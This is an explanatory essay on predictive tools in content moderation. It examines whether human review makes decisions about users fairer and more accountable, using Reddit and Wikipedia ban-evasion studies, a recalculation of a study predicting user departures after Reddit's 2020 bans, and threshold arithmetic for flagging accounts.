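# Predictive tools and human moderators: accountability and fairness in decisions about users

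## The argument for keeping the decision with a person

Content moderation means enforcing a platform's or community's rules on what users post and do. Software now does much of this work on social networks, discussion sites, online marketplaces and collaborative projects such as Wikipedia. Some of this software estimates how likely it is that a post breaks a rule, for instance, or that a new account belongs to someone moderators have already banned. Many of the researchers who build these predictive tools think a person should still make the decision.

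### Moderators and their powers

Volunteers make the vast majority of content decisions on Reddit, which has many thousands of communities called subreddits, as Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) note in *The Gray Area*. These moderators write their community's rules, approve posts, remove harmful ones and explain the removals, according to *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (2022). They can delete content and ban users within their subreddit, but they cannot ban anyone from the whole site, as Habib, Musa and colleagues (2022) explain in *Are Proactive Interventions for Reddit Communities Feasible?* Reddit's paid administrators can do that. They can also hide a user's posts from everyone else, keep a subreddit off the front page and out of search results (a "quarantine"), or close it.

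Platforms such as Instagram and X pay reviewers to apply one central set of rules. These reviewers often lack the cultural context of the community whose posts they judge, according to *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024). *CoPE* (2025), a paper about a small language model for labelling content, reports that frontline reviewers are largely not allowed to use discretion. Platforms write black-and-white instructions so that different reviewers reach the same answer, and the specialist teams who may consider the wider context see only a tiny fraction of cases. Volunteer moderators have more room for judgement, but *AppealMod* (2023) describes them sorting through toxic material and then facing harassment from users angry about a decision.

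An intervention is any measure that a moderator or platform takes against a user or a post. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users why they imposed one and to file these "statements of reasons" in a public database. The technical guide to that database, the European Commission's *API and Schema*, gives a fairly complete list of interventions. A platform can remove content, block access to it, show it to fewer people, add an age limit or a label, or stop others from interacting with it. It can also stop payments to a user, or suspend or close the account. In *Beyond Trial-and-Error*, Tessa, Cima and colleagues (2024) group such measures into hard interventions, which permanently remove a post, a user or a group, and soft ones, which warn about content and leave it up.

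### What the tools predict

The simplest prediction is that a post already breaks a rule. Crossmod, a system that Tessa and colleagues describe, learns from removals across many subreddits and flags posts that moderators would probably remove. A reviewer who doubts the result can check the post against the rule.

Other tools predict that someone will break a rule later. Habib and colleagues trained models to identify subreddits that would later be banned or quarantined, and *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) mentions models that predict bans up to nine months ahead. In *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022) asked which banned Wikipedia users would return under a new name. The accounts of future evaders had been active for a median of 18 days, compared with 4 hours for other banned accounts. They had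 also made more edits (15 compared with 3) and contained fewer swear words. None of these traits is an offence, and a reviewer checking such a prediction has no violation to examine because it has not happened yet.

Niverthi and colleagues also built tools for a different question, whether two accounts belong to one person. One tool compares a new account with accounts that moderators banned earlier, and another looks for the predecessor of a reported account. *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (2025) separates this ban evasion, where the new account is created only after the ban, from sockpuppetry, where one person runs several accounts at once. The question has a factual answer, but moderators can seldom see it directly, so they infer it from similar usernames, shared interests and writing style. Their older methods also make mistakes, because two people in the same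 place can have the same internet address.

Finally, a tool can predict how a user will react to an intervention. Tessa and colleagues tried to identify the users who would leave Reddit after the company closed about 2,000 subreddits in June 2020. Such a forecast doesn't show whether anyone broke a rule. An administrator who knew that a user would leave would still have to decide whether that was a reason for or against intervening.

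### How much the tool decides

The most limited use of a prediction is as advice. In *Mind Your Ps and Qs* (2025), moderators saw a prediction of how well their community would receive a post. They used it to confirm their own view or as a reason to look more closely, and did not act on it alone. The tool was for rewarding good posts, though, where a mistake harms a user much less than a wrongful ban does. Moderators with a long queue of suspected offences may behave differently.

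Further along the scale, the software acts first and a person reviews the result afterwards. Reddit's AutoModerator lets volunteers write rules that automatically remove posts or flag them for a moderator. In an example from Alipour and colleagues, AutoModerator removed a comment because of a word in it, one moderator restored it, and another removed it again.

In the most automated systems, software makes the decision and no person reviews it, unless perhaps the user appeals. This is common. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* records about 3.8 billion decisions over 180 days from 367 platforms, including marketplaces, and the platforms described 43% of them as fully automated. The other labels are "partially automated" and "not automated", and a separate field records whether software detected the item.

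Those labels may not be reliable. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the filings of the eight largest social media platforms in the EU for the second half of 2025. TikTok filed 91% of its decisions as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual even though they came almost instantly, which seems inconsistent with a person reading each post. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their periodic reports but filed no decision as fully automated. "Partially automated" is also a very broad category, covering both a moderator who spends ten minutes on a flag and a reviewer who clicks "confirm" four hundred times a day.

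### The argument and its premises

The case for staying near the advice end often takes up very little space. Tessa and colleagues make it in one sentence of their ethics paragraph: a model of this kind "should not replace human decision-making", and its job is to assist the moderators, so that interventions stay fair and accountable. Habib and colleagues likewise want tools that help human administrators without replacing them. Neither paper sets out why a person in that position would have the desired effect. For the conclusion to follow, something like these four premises has to hold:

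1. Predictions err, and they carry the bias of past moderation.
2. A person can notice this in the case at hand.
3. A person can be made to answer for the decision.
4. Interventions are fairer as a result.

The arguments from fairness and accountability can each be tested, and one can fail without the other. If people do not notice errors, a community might still want a person who answers for the outcome. If people notice errors but nobody calls them to account, the argument from fairness may hold while the argument from accountability does not.

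Another reason to involve people would apply even if the tools made no errors. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation includes deliberation, appeals and the interpretation of a community's values, and that AI can only look backward. Even a tool that reproduced every past decision perfectly would leave open whether the community now wants to decide differently. This argument seems right for contested cases and changes to the rules, but it is much less persuasive for the ten-thousandth copy of the same spam link. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that has pressed platforms for transparency about automation, assumes the software will remain, and York and McSherry (2026) titled their essay for the group *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*.

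### Predictions err and inherit bias

A tool's error rate depends on which errors one counts. In an invented example, a tool looks for ban evaders among 10,000 new accounts, 100 of which belong to evaders.

| | Evader | Not an evader | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is how common the predicted thing is among all users, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of true cases that the tool flags: 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags: 495 of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct: 80 of 575, or about 14%. So a tool that catches four evaders in five, and wrongly flags only one innocent account in twenty, still produces a list on which six names out of seven are innocent. The reason is that innocent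 accounts are so much more numerous. In general,

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

With the same tool and a base rate of 10%, precision rises to 64%.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that the tool gets right, hides this. The tool in the table is right about 95% of the time, but a tool that never flagged anybody would be right 99% of the time. Trujillo and colleagues list similar figures from platforms' filings about their own systems. For user content, YouTube reports an accuracy of 98.9%, a precision of 86% and a recall of 0.15%. Taken at face value, this means the system misses more than 99 of every 100 violations but is still nearly always right, because violations are rare. Facebook reports an accuracy of 100% after rounding, with a recall of 52%.

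Research papers often use another measure, AUC. Niverthi and colleagues report an AUC of 0.78 for predicting future evaders, which means that the model scores a randomly chosen future evader above another randomly chosen banned user 78% of the time. Because AUC does not depend on the base rate, a moderator cannot tell from it how many people on a list will be wrongly flagged.

Predictive tools pick up bias from the examples they learn from. Tessa and colleagues acknowledge that predictive models can reflect the biases in moderation histories, and the ban evasion data show how this could happen. Niverthi and colleagues could only include evaders whom Wikipedia's moderators had caught, and they deliberately left out people who came back and then behaved. They cite Reddit's own figures, which indicate that its moderators identify about 10% of evaders. If moderators look harder at some users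 than at others, those users will be overrepresented among the evaders caught, and a model trained on these cases will direct attention back to them. To test for this, people can label a random sample of accounts, including ones that nobody suspected, and compare the tool's errors on that sample with its errors on the cases moderators chose.

### A person can notice

To correct a prediction, a reviewer needs information that the tool lacks or weighs badly, enough time to use it, and permission to disagree. Volunteer moderators on Reddit tend to know their community and are free to overrule a bot, but Alipour and colleagues point out that they are often short of time. Paid frontline reviewers who must apply a code without discretion may lack permission to disagree, in which case their review does little more than apply the same code again.

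There is some direct evidence that volunteers notice bots' mistakes. Alipour and colleagues studied 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 subreddits over five years, 44% of them by bots. About one action in seven belonged to a disputed case, in which at least two moderators, human or bot, took opposite actions on the same comment. Among the disputed cases that involved a bot, 87% began with the bot and ended with a human, and in 93% of those sequences a human approval came directly after the bot's removal. These are mostly political communities that chose to publish their logs, and the data stop in November 2022, so the bots were largely simpler than today's. A more serious limit is that a case counts as disputed only if somebody stepped in, so the 87% doesn't account for wrongful removals that no human opened.

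A proper test of human review needs cases whose right answer the researchers already know, including some wrong flags, and a count of how many wrong flags and how many correct ones the reviewers overturn. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Habib and colleagues hope that models that show the reasons for a score will let administrators use their own expertise to overrule it. They also list as an advantage that predictions give administrators, who fear a backlash, a scientific rationale for their decisions. These two benefits conflict somewhat, since an administrator who needs the score to defend a decision has less reason to go against it.

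### A person can answer for the decision

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) defines accountability more narrowly than common usage, in which "accountable" often means little more than "good". Bovens proposed this definition for the study of European government, but it also fits moderation well. For Bovens, accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These need not be formal punishments. An ombudsman often cannot impose any, but can expose a failure and leave others to act on it. Without some possibility of consequences, however, the actor is merely providing information.

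Transparency is therefore not enough for accountability. A statement of reasons tells a user what the platform did and why. But if the user cannot question it before somebody with the power to judge, and whoever made the decision cannot face consequences, the platform has not been held to account. One can test this premise on an actual decision by identifying who had to explain it, to whom, who could question it, and what consequences the decision-maker could have faced.

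Bovens's definition also creates a difficulty for the argument, because the actor can be an organisation. A company that lets software decide could be made to explain itself, answer questions and pay a fine, so the definition does not by itself require a human decision in each case. It requires that either the reviewer or the company answer to a forum, and a reviewer whom nobody ever questions does not meet that requirement.

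### Fairer in what sense

"Fair" can mean at least three things here. It can mean that errors fall evenly across groups. A tool that wrongly flags 5% of innocent long-standing users and 15% of innocent newcomers is unfair in this sense. It can also mean that two people who post the same thing in the same circumstances get the same response. Finally, it can refer to a procedure in which users learn the reason for a decision, can put their side to someone impartial, and can get mistakes corrected.

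Handing a decision to a person does not make it fairer in every sense. A word filter treats identical comments identically but gives nobody a hearing. Moderators who weigh context can give users a hearing, but they disagree with one another. In the logs that Alipour and colleagues studied, 54% of the actions in disputed cases came from cases that involved no bot. Some of that disagreement probably reflects care, since two identical comments are not equivalent if one quotes an insult to object to it. Some presumably depends on who was on duty. People may also even out errors between groups or add their own prejudices. To test whether human decisions are fairer, a study would have to run the same cases with and without a human decision and score the results separately on each sense of fairness.

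## Predicting how users will react to a ban

Reddit closed about 2,000 subreddits on 29 June 2020, in what is often called the Great Ban. One was r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump and one of the most popular political communities on the site. Reddit had quarantined it a year earlier and later restricted who could moderate it. Tessa and colleagues call this approach trial and error, because a platform intervenes, waits months to see what happens, then tries something harsher, while the users it is worried about go on posting. They wanted to know whether a platform could estimate the effect of an intervention beforehand. As a first test, they tried to predict which users would stop posting on Reddit after the ban.

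Part of their reason is commercial. A platform loses revenue when users leave, and influential users may take their followers with them.

### Who counts as having left

The data cover 15 of the largest closed subreddits. About 194,000 people had commented in them in the seven months before the ban, and the researchers kept only those who had commented every month. Removing bots left 16,828 users, and dropping 288 who had never commented elsewhere on Reddit left 16,540. The model therefore covers fewer than one in ten of the people who had commented in these communities and uses no data on casual visitors.

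Nobody could comment in a closed subreddit, so the researchers followed the same users elsewhere on the site. They collected 13.8 million comments from outside the closed communities, 8.2 million from the seven months before the ban and 5.6 million from the seven months after. They used the later comments only to establish who had left.

They used two definitions of leaving:

- Under the strict one, a user left if they made no comment at all in the seven months after the ban. This applied to 14.9% of users.
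- Under the lenient one, a user could go on commenting for up to four months and still count as having left if they were silent for the last three. This applied to 26.9%.

Roughly one user in eight stayed after the ban and then left. Both definitions track accounts rather than people. Someone who kept reading without commenting counts as having left, and so does someone who came back under a new name to evade the ban. Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2024), who assembled the data, put departures at 15.6% in *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, against about 2% in a comparison group, which helps in judging whether the ban caused them. The prediction study's figure of 14.9% is probably slightly lower because that study removed 297 nearly inactive accounts as outliers.

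### The features and the training

For each user, the researchers calculated 142 features, which are numbers describing what the user had done before the ban.

| Class | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | 30 | number of comments, average time between them, whether the monthly count was rising or falling |
| Toxicity | 40 | automatic scores for insults, threats and attacks on identity, plus positive or negative tone |
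| Writing style | 36 | parts of speech, readability |
| Relations | 36 | votes received, share of activity in the closed subreddits, threads started |

They then trained seven types of model in the following steps:

1. They split the 16,243 remaining users into a training set of 12,994 and a test set of 3,249, with the same share of leavers in each.
2. For the simpler models they evened out the training data. With 85 stayers for every 15 leavers, a model can do well by predicting that everybody stays. They discarded some stayers and generated artificial leavers resembling the real ones until the ratio was 60 to 40.
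3. They chose how many features each of these simpler models should use, between 10 and 80. To compare the options they trained on nine tenths of the training set, checked the result on the remaining tenth, and rotated.
4. They tuned each model's settings in a similar way, retrained it on the whole training set, and evaluated it on the test set.

Gradient boosting did best. It builds a series of small decision trees, each fitted to the remaining errors of the earlier trees. It was trained on all 142 features and the original, uneven data, because models of this kind can handle both.

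The most informative feature by far was whether a user's commenting outside the closed subreddits had been rising or falling. Users whose commenting elsewhere was already falling tended to leave Reddit altogether once their main community had gone. More toxic users and those who took part in few other communities were also more likely to leave. Writing style contributed little to the predictions. An administrator could see much of this from a user's profile, which should make the predictions easier to check than those of many models.

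### What 0.914 means

The best model's headline score is a micro F1 of 0.914. F1 combines precision and recall into a single number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

"Micro" means that the researchers pooled leavers and stayers before calculating the F1 score. Each user gets exactly one of two labels, so each mistake is a false positive for one label and a miss for the other. Pooled precision, recall and F1 therefore all equal accuracy, so the model labelled 91.4% of the 3,249 test users correctly and about 280 incorrectly.

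Tessa and colleagues report a precision of 0.658 and a recall of 0.736 for leavers. They do not give the number of mistakes of each kind, but it can be calculated from these figures as a multiple of L, the number of leavers in the test set.

- The model found 0.736L leavers and missed 0.264L.
- Those it found make up 65.8% of everyone it flagged, so it flagged 0.736L ÷ 0.658 = 1.119L users, of whom 0.383L stayed.
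- All mistakes together are 0.264L + 0.383L = 0.647L. Setting this equal to 280 gives L ≈ 433.

On these figures there were 433 leavers and 485 flagged users, of whom 166 were wrong flags, and the model missed 114 leavers.

There is a problem with this result. The paper also gives the share of leavers as 14.9%, and 14.9% of 3,249 is 485, not 433. It looks as though precision and recall have changed places in the printed table. With a precision of 0.736 and a recall of 0.658, there are 485 leavers and 433 flags, and the accuracy still comes to 0.914. A second table in the paper supports this. For a different model it lists a precision of 0.002 with a recall of 0.5, which would require the model to flag about 120,000 of the 3,249 users. The swap does not affect F1, since the formula treats precision and recall alike. The corrected counts are:

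| | Left | Stayed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as leaving | 319 | 114 | 433 |
| Not flagged | 166 | 2,650 | 2,816 |
| Total | 485 | 2,764 | 3,249 |

About a quarter of the flagged users stayed, and the model missed about a third of those who left. If the printed order is correct, the 114 and the 166 should be swapped.

Predicting that nobody leaves would have been right for 2,764 users, or 85% (87% on the printed order). The model cuts the number of mistakes from 485 to 280, a real improvement but a much smaller one than readers might expect from its 91.4% accuracy. In an earlier version of the paper, the best model scored 0.800, below that 85%, but it was still more useful because predicting that nobody leaves never identifies a leaver. The F1 for leavers alone is a better guide than accuracy, and it is 0.695 for the final model. Under the lenient definition, it drops to 0.590,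 and accuracy is 0.808, compared with about 0.73 for predicting that nobody leaves.

The earlier version also broke the results down by how active users had been. F1 for predicting departures was 0.400 among users with more than 731 comments and 0.517 among those with 55 or fewer. The model was worst at predicting departures among the most active users, who matter most to a platform. Accuracy was higher for the most active users than for the least active, 0.848 against 0.688, because few of the most active users left.

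### Communities the model had not seen

All of these figures come from test users who belonged to the same communities as the training users. When an administrator is considering a ban, however, the model has not been trained on that community's reactions. To simulate this, Tessa and colleagues trained gradient boosting on 14 of the 15 subreddits, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until each subreddit had been the test case.

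On average, F1 for leavers fell from 0.695 to 0.412 under the strict definition, and accuracy fell from 0.914 to 0.777. The researchers describe this as "the absence of substantial performance degradation" and conclude that the model learned patterns that generalise.

That seems too generous. Their averages give every subreddit the same weight, so r/imgoingtohellforthis2, with 10 test users, counts as much as r/ChapoTrapHouse, with 8,471. If each subreddit counts in proportion to its users, average accuracy is about 58%, far below the 85% you would get by predicting that everybody stays.

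The averages also don't show how much the errors vary between communities, but the same arithmetic as before gives the counts for each one. For r/ChapoTrapHouse, a left-wing forum, the paper reports a precision of 0.111, a recall of 0.859 and an accuracy of 0.367. The model therefore mislabelled 63.3% of 8,471 users, or 5,362 people. If L users left, the model missed 0.141L of them and wrongly flagged 0.859L × (1 ÷ 0.111 − 1) = 6.88L stayers. These errors total 7.02L, so L ≈ 764. That leaves 7,707 stayers, of whom the model wrongly flagged about 5,250, a false-positive rate of 68%. The results for the five largest communities follow (the counts could be off by a few users because the published figures are rounded).

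| Subreddit | Users | Left | Flagged | Flagged wrongly | False-positive rate | Leavers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/ChapoTrapHouse | 8,471 | 764 | 5,910 | 5,254 | 68% | 86% |
| r/The_Donald | 3,539 | 836 | 537 | 107 | 4% | 51% |
| r/ConsumeProduct | 1,098 | 303 | 31 | 6 | 1% | 8% |
| r/DarkHumorAndMemes | 929 | 115 | 98 | 26 | 3% | 63% |
| r/GenderCritical | 918 | 305 | 382 | 173 | 28% | 69% |

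The precision and recall columns appear to be in the right order in this part of the paper. Cima and colleagues counted departures directly and found that 9.6% of regular r/ChapoTrapHouse users and 23.9% of regular r/The_Donald users left. The table implies similar rates, 9.0% and 23.6%, for a slightly different selection of users. If the columns were swapped here too, the table would imply that 70% of r/ChapoTrapHouse users left.

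Among members who stayed on Reddit, those in r/ChapoTrapHouse were about 17 times as likely as those in r/The_Donald to be wrongly flagged as leavers. This is unfair in the sense that errors fall unevenly across groups, which here are political opponents. Only about 11% of the flags in r/ChapoTrapHouse were right, little better than the 9% expected from picking names at random. In r/ConsumeProduct the model instead missed most leavers, finding about 25 of 303. In r/TheNewRight, which had 144 users, it found none.

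The researchers attribute the variation to differences between the communities, and found that it had little to do with how many members two subreddits shared. Another explanation is that r/ChapoTrapHouse supplied about half of all the users and lost an unusually small share of them, so a model trained without it learned mostly from communities where leaving was more common. That model's scores still gave some indication of which r/ChapoTrapHouse users would leave (AUC 0.685). A stricter threshold would therefore have reduced wrong flags, but an administrator would not have known to set one until after the ban.

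The gap between the two largest communities appears only in the final version of the paper. In the earlier version, the same arithmetic gives false-positive rates of 18% for r/ChapoTrapHouse and 17% for r/The_Donald. The revision raised the headline score from 0.800 to 0.914 and slightly raised the mean F1 on unseen communities, from 0.341 to 0.412, but it also moved a large share of the errors onto one community. Comparing the two versions by their average scores would therefore favor the more uneven one.

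Under the lenient definition, the researchers point out that the model kept about 91% of its F1 on unseen communities (0.535 against 0.590). But its AUC fell from 0.816 to 0.535, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. F1 held up because the model flagged so many users that it caught most of those who left. In r/ChapoTrapHouse it was right about one user in four.

A person who reviews predictions one case at a time may miss errors that are obvious only in the total. Someone who checked each of the 5,910 flagged members of r/ChapoTrapHouse might find every flag plausible, since many of those members had presumably been commenting less. But the model flagged 70% of the community, and no community in the data lost more than about a third of its regular users. A reviewer who sees only single cases would need someone else to check the totals.

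### Estimating how many will change, and not who

Tessa and colleagues acknowledge that a platform may not need to know which users will leave, and may prefer not to for privacy reasons. An estimate of how many will leave would often be enough. Two of the same researchers and three others took up this idea in *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation*, which studies the same ban and nearly the same users. It treats the problem as quantification, which means estimating the share of a group in each category without trying to classify each member correctly.

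The study has three outcomes: how much a user comments, how toxic the comments are, and how varied the user's communities are. For each outcome, the researchers compared users before and after the ban and sorted them into five levels. A change of up to 20% in either direction counts as no variation, between 20% and 55% as moderate, and anything larger as high. A user who went from 100 comments to 40 would be "highly decreased". The number of features rose from 142 to 753, about half of them embeddings, which are numerical summaries of what a user's comments mean.

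The obvious way to estimate the share of users who will leave is to classify every user and count those flagged as leavers. This gives a fairly good estimate when the wrong flags and the missed leavers nearly cancel out, as they did in the abandonment study's ordinary test, where the model flagged 433 users and 485 left. In r/ChapoTrapHouse the errors did not cancel out, and the same method would have forecast 5,910 departures when there were 764.

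There is a standard correction for this. If the recall and false-positive rate are known, then

share who leave = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate).

For the ordinary test this gives (13.3% − 4.1%) ÷ (65.8% − 4.1%) = 14.9%, which is exactly right. If an administrator had used the same error rates for r/ChapoTrapHouse, where the model flagged 69.8% of users, the formula would have given (69.8% − 4.1%) ÷ 61.7%, or about 106% of users leaving, which is impossible. The correction works only if the error rates measured on old communities still hold in the new one.

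The researchers compared plain counting with a version of this correction and with a third method, which did best. The third method averages a model's probabilities for each user to get a first estimate of the group's shares of leavers and stayers. It then adjusts every user's probability to fit those shares, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. This works well when groups differ in their mix of users, such as the share of leavers, but leavers look much the same everywhere. It works less well if leavers in one community behave like stayers in another. The researchers note that most work on quantification has tested methods on differences in the mix of users, and much less on other differences.

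Their own test also focuses on the mix. They trained on 8,000 randomly chosen users, then drew 1,000 samples of 500 from the remaining users, with widely varying proportions of the five levels, and measured how far the estimates were from the truth. They repeated this with five random splits. This is a demanding test of whether the method can handle unusual proportions. But users from all 15 communities were on both sides of every split, so the test never included a community that was new to the model, as r/ChapoTrapHouse was.

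The 2026 version of *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* concludes that changes in activity and toxicity can be estimated "reliably", while changes in the variety of communities are much harder to estimate. The test used different mixes of the same people, so "reliably" probably applies only to such mixes. Past trends best predicted activity, and past toxicity best predicted toxicity. Using a selected subset of the 753 features instead of all of them reduced the error by 17% for activity, about 25% for toxicity and 20% for variety. The researchers chose the subset using the same error measure they report, so these gains may be somewhat overstated.

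#### What this does for privacy

The output is better for privacy than a list of names. Knowing that 15% of a community will probably leave gives nobody a reason to treat any one member differently, unless the community is very small. However, the method still profiles people, because it computes a probability for every user to get the total, and a platform could keep those probabilities and use them. Whether it does depends on its policy and on what the system stores.

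The follow-up uses more intrusive inputs than the first study, including software's guesses at each user's age and gender, and personality traits and moral values inferred from their comments. Tessa and colleagues had recommended weighing sensitive attributes against their predictive value and avoiding them where possible. The follow-up's results provide a decent case for leaving them out. When the researchers tested each of the nine groups of features alone, the group containing these traits had the second-highest average error. That group could still improve predictions when combined with other features, but a platform would have to show this before collecting such data.

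#### Which decisions it can support

An estimate of the share of users in each group suits decisions about a whole community. An administrator could use it to judge how many people a ban would drive away, or to anticipate a rise in toxic comments elsewhere and warn the moderators of the communities likely to receive them. It could also help compare a ban with a quarantine, but that would require a separate model for quarantines, because these models were trained only on bans. The patterns are correlations, so they don't show that changing one of the features would change how people react.

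A forecast of the share of users who will leave cannot support decisions about a particular user. An administrator who knows that 15% will leave does not know whom to contact, warn or exempt. Those decisions need individual predictions like those in the abandonment study, which come with errors. Neither kind of prediction can settle whether a community should be closed, because neither shows whether its members broke the rules.

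Where these estimates do suit a decision, they still need to be tested on a different ban. Both studies rely on one intervention on one day in 2020, and even the communities that the first study held out were closed in the same wave. *The Big Ban Theory* (Cerulli, Cima and colleagues, 2026) has since provided data on 25 interventions between 2015 and 2023, covering 339,125 users of Reddit and of Voat, a site to which some banned communities moved. The interventions include quarantines and removals of posts as well as bans. Researchers could train a model on the earlier bans and see how well it predicts the later ones, which is much closer to an administrator's task. They would first need a new definition of leaving, because the dataset follows users for only three months after each intervention, and under the lenient definition a user can keep commenting for four months and still count as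 having left.

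## From a score to a flag

Before a prediction can affect a user, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score at which the platform acts. A platform can set more than one, for instance a low threshold for drawing a moderator's attention and a higher one for acting without a moderator.

### What a threshold implies

Suppose a tool estimates a probability p that an account belongs to a ban evader, and the platform can either ban the account or leave it alone. A correct decision has a loss of zero, a wrongful ban has a loss of C_wrong, and a missed evader has a loss of C_miss.

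- If the platform bans the account, the user is innocent with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_wrong.
- If the platform leaves the account alone, the expected cost is p × C_miss.

Banning is worthwhile only when (1 − p) × C_wrong is less than p × C_miss. Adding p × C_wrong to both sides gives C_wrong < p × (C_wrong + C_miss), and therefore

p > C_wrong ÷ (C_wrong + C_miss).

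If a wrongful ban is nine times as bad as a missed one, the threshold is 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.9.

Nobody can measure these harms precisely, and they differ between users, since losing a ten-year-old account hurts more than losing one opened this morning. But the formula also works in reverse, so a threshold t implies that a wrongful ban is t ÷ (1 − t) times as bad as failing to ban someone who should be banned. A platform that bans at 0.5, a common default in classification software, is treating the two mistakes as equally bad, whether or not anybody there believes that. Whoever sets the threshold makes this judgement for every user before any case is reviewed.

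The rule also assumes that the score is a real probability, and often it isn't. For their simpler models, Tessa and colleagues rebalanced the training data so that 40% of the users in it were leavers, when the true share was 14.9%. This inflates the scores. Multiplying the odds by (0.149 ÷ 0.851) ÷ (0.4 ÷ 0.6), or about 0.26, corrects for it. A score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, then becomes odds of about 2.4 to 1, a probability of 70%. A platform that applied the 0.9 threshold to the raw scores would be wrong about three times in ten at that score, instead of the intended one in ten.

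A platform can also pay a person to review the account. If a review costs r and the reviewer is always right, a review beats leaving the account alone when p × C_miss is more than r, and it beats an immediate ban when (1 − p) × C_wrong is more than r. With C_miss = 1, C_wrong = 9 and r = 0.05, a review is the best choice for every probability between 0.05 and about 0.994. At these costs, a score of 0.2 is high enough to justify a review but not an immediate ban. Real reviewers make mistakes, and the range where review is the best choice shrinks as they make more of them.

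### A million accounts

A tool that sends accounts to human reviewers will usually flag many innocent people. In an invented example, a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, and 0.5% of them evade a ban. The tool has 80% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. It catches 4,000 evaders and misses 1,000, but it also flags 19,900 innocent accounts, so only about 17% of its 23,900 flags are correct.

If a wrongful ban is nine times as bad as a miss, banning everyone on this list would do as much harm as 19,900 × 9 + 1,000 = 180,100 misses. Doing nothing would result in 5,000 misses. So the tool is useful only if something sorts the list afterwards.

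Reviewing the list at two minutes per account takes about 800 hours, a week's work for 20 people. At twenty seconds per account it takes about 130 hours, which three or four people can manage in a week. In both cases the platform can truthfully promise that a person looked at every account before a ban. But deciding whether two accounts belong to the same person means reading and comparing posts from both, and hardly anyone can do that in twenty seconds, so a reviewer working at that pace will mostly rely on the score.

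Even if the reviewers confirm all 4,000 correct flags, they must also reject about 98% of the wrong ones for the platform to be better off with the tool than without it. If one wrongful ban cancels out the benefit of nine correct ones, 444 wrongful bans would cancel out the benefit of all 4,000. Automation bias is one reason to doubt that hurried reviewers would reject that many wrong flags.

The platform could instead raise the threshold and spend more time on each case. Suppose the stricter threshold cuts recall to 50% and the false-positive rate to 0.2%.

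| Policy | Flagged | Correct | Evaders not flagged | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold, two minutes each | 23,900 | 4,000 | 1,000 | about 800 hours |
| Original threshold, twenty seconds each | 23,900 | 4,000 | 1,000 | about 130 hours |
| Stricter threshold, two minutes each | 4,490 | 2,500 | 2,500 | about 150 hours |

The last two policies need similar staffing. The stricter threshold misses 1,500 more evaders, which is as bad as 167 wrongful bans. The stricter threshold is still better if reviewers with two minutes per case would wrongly ban more than 167 of the 19,900 innocent people on their list. A platform that promises human review should therefore publish the time spent per case along with the number of cases reviewed.

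### Acting first and reviewing afterwards

Streamers on the live-streaming site Twitch can ban viewers from their channel's chat, but a banned viewer can return with a new account. In November 2021, after months of organised harassment, Twitch launched a tool called Suspicious User Detection. It compares a user's chat behaviour and account details with those of banned accounts, according to *Troll Recognition*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

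According to the technology news site Silicon Republic, the tool had two thresholds at launch. If it rated a user a "likely" evader, it kept the user's messages out of the chat and showed them only to the streamer and the channel's moderators, who could leave the restriction in place, lift it or ban the user. If it rated a user a "possible" evader, it let the messages appear as normal but flagged the account to the streamer and moderators. Twitch switched the tool on by default, and streamers could adjust it or turn it off.

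The first of these measures is an automated decision, because the tool silences the user before anyone has looked. Twitch said it did not ban users automatically because the predictions would include false positives. This fits the threshold rule, since hiding a message harms an innocent user less than a ban does and so needs less certainty. But hiding a message does more harm than it seems to, because a live chat moves on within seconds and a message released ten minutes later is almost useless, and on a channel where nobody checks, the restriction stays in place.

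PC Gamer's *Twitch's new 'machine learning' ban evasion detector will be switched on* describes the strictest setting as an automatic ban, while FictionTalk's *Twitch battles ban evasion using machine learning* (2021) describes it as keeping both groups out of the chat. FictionTalk's version fits Twitch's own explanation better.

Twitch also said the tool would learn from what moderators did with its flags. That could reduce errors if moderators look at each case. But if a busy streamer leaves a restriction in place and the tool counts this as agreement, this will reinforce its mistakes.

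Reddit's site-wide spam filter also acts first, but it normally shows moderators only that "Auto" removed a post, not why. In 2021 a fault briefly exposed the details to a volunteer moderator, who published them five years later in *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals* (lyra, 2026). One entry, apparently with made-up names, lists a spam score of 0.729, an account less than an hour and a half old, four reports, the user's internet provider, email service and browser, and the language settings. The account's age and the number of reports would have helped a moderator check the removal. The connection details are more sensitive, and Reddit has a fair privacy reason for withholding them from volunteers. But a moderator who sees none of this can judge only the text of the post, which may look harmless even when the filter is right.

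### Letting moderators set the conditions

Crossmod, which learns from removals across many subreddits, lets each community's moderators set the conditions for when it can act by itself. It can remove a comment that meets those conditions before anyone reads it. Moderators can choose to review everything else, so two communities with the same model can automate quite different amounts of their moderation.

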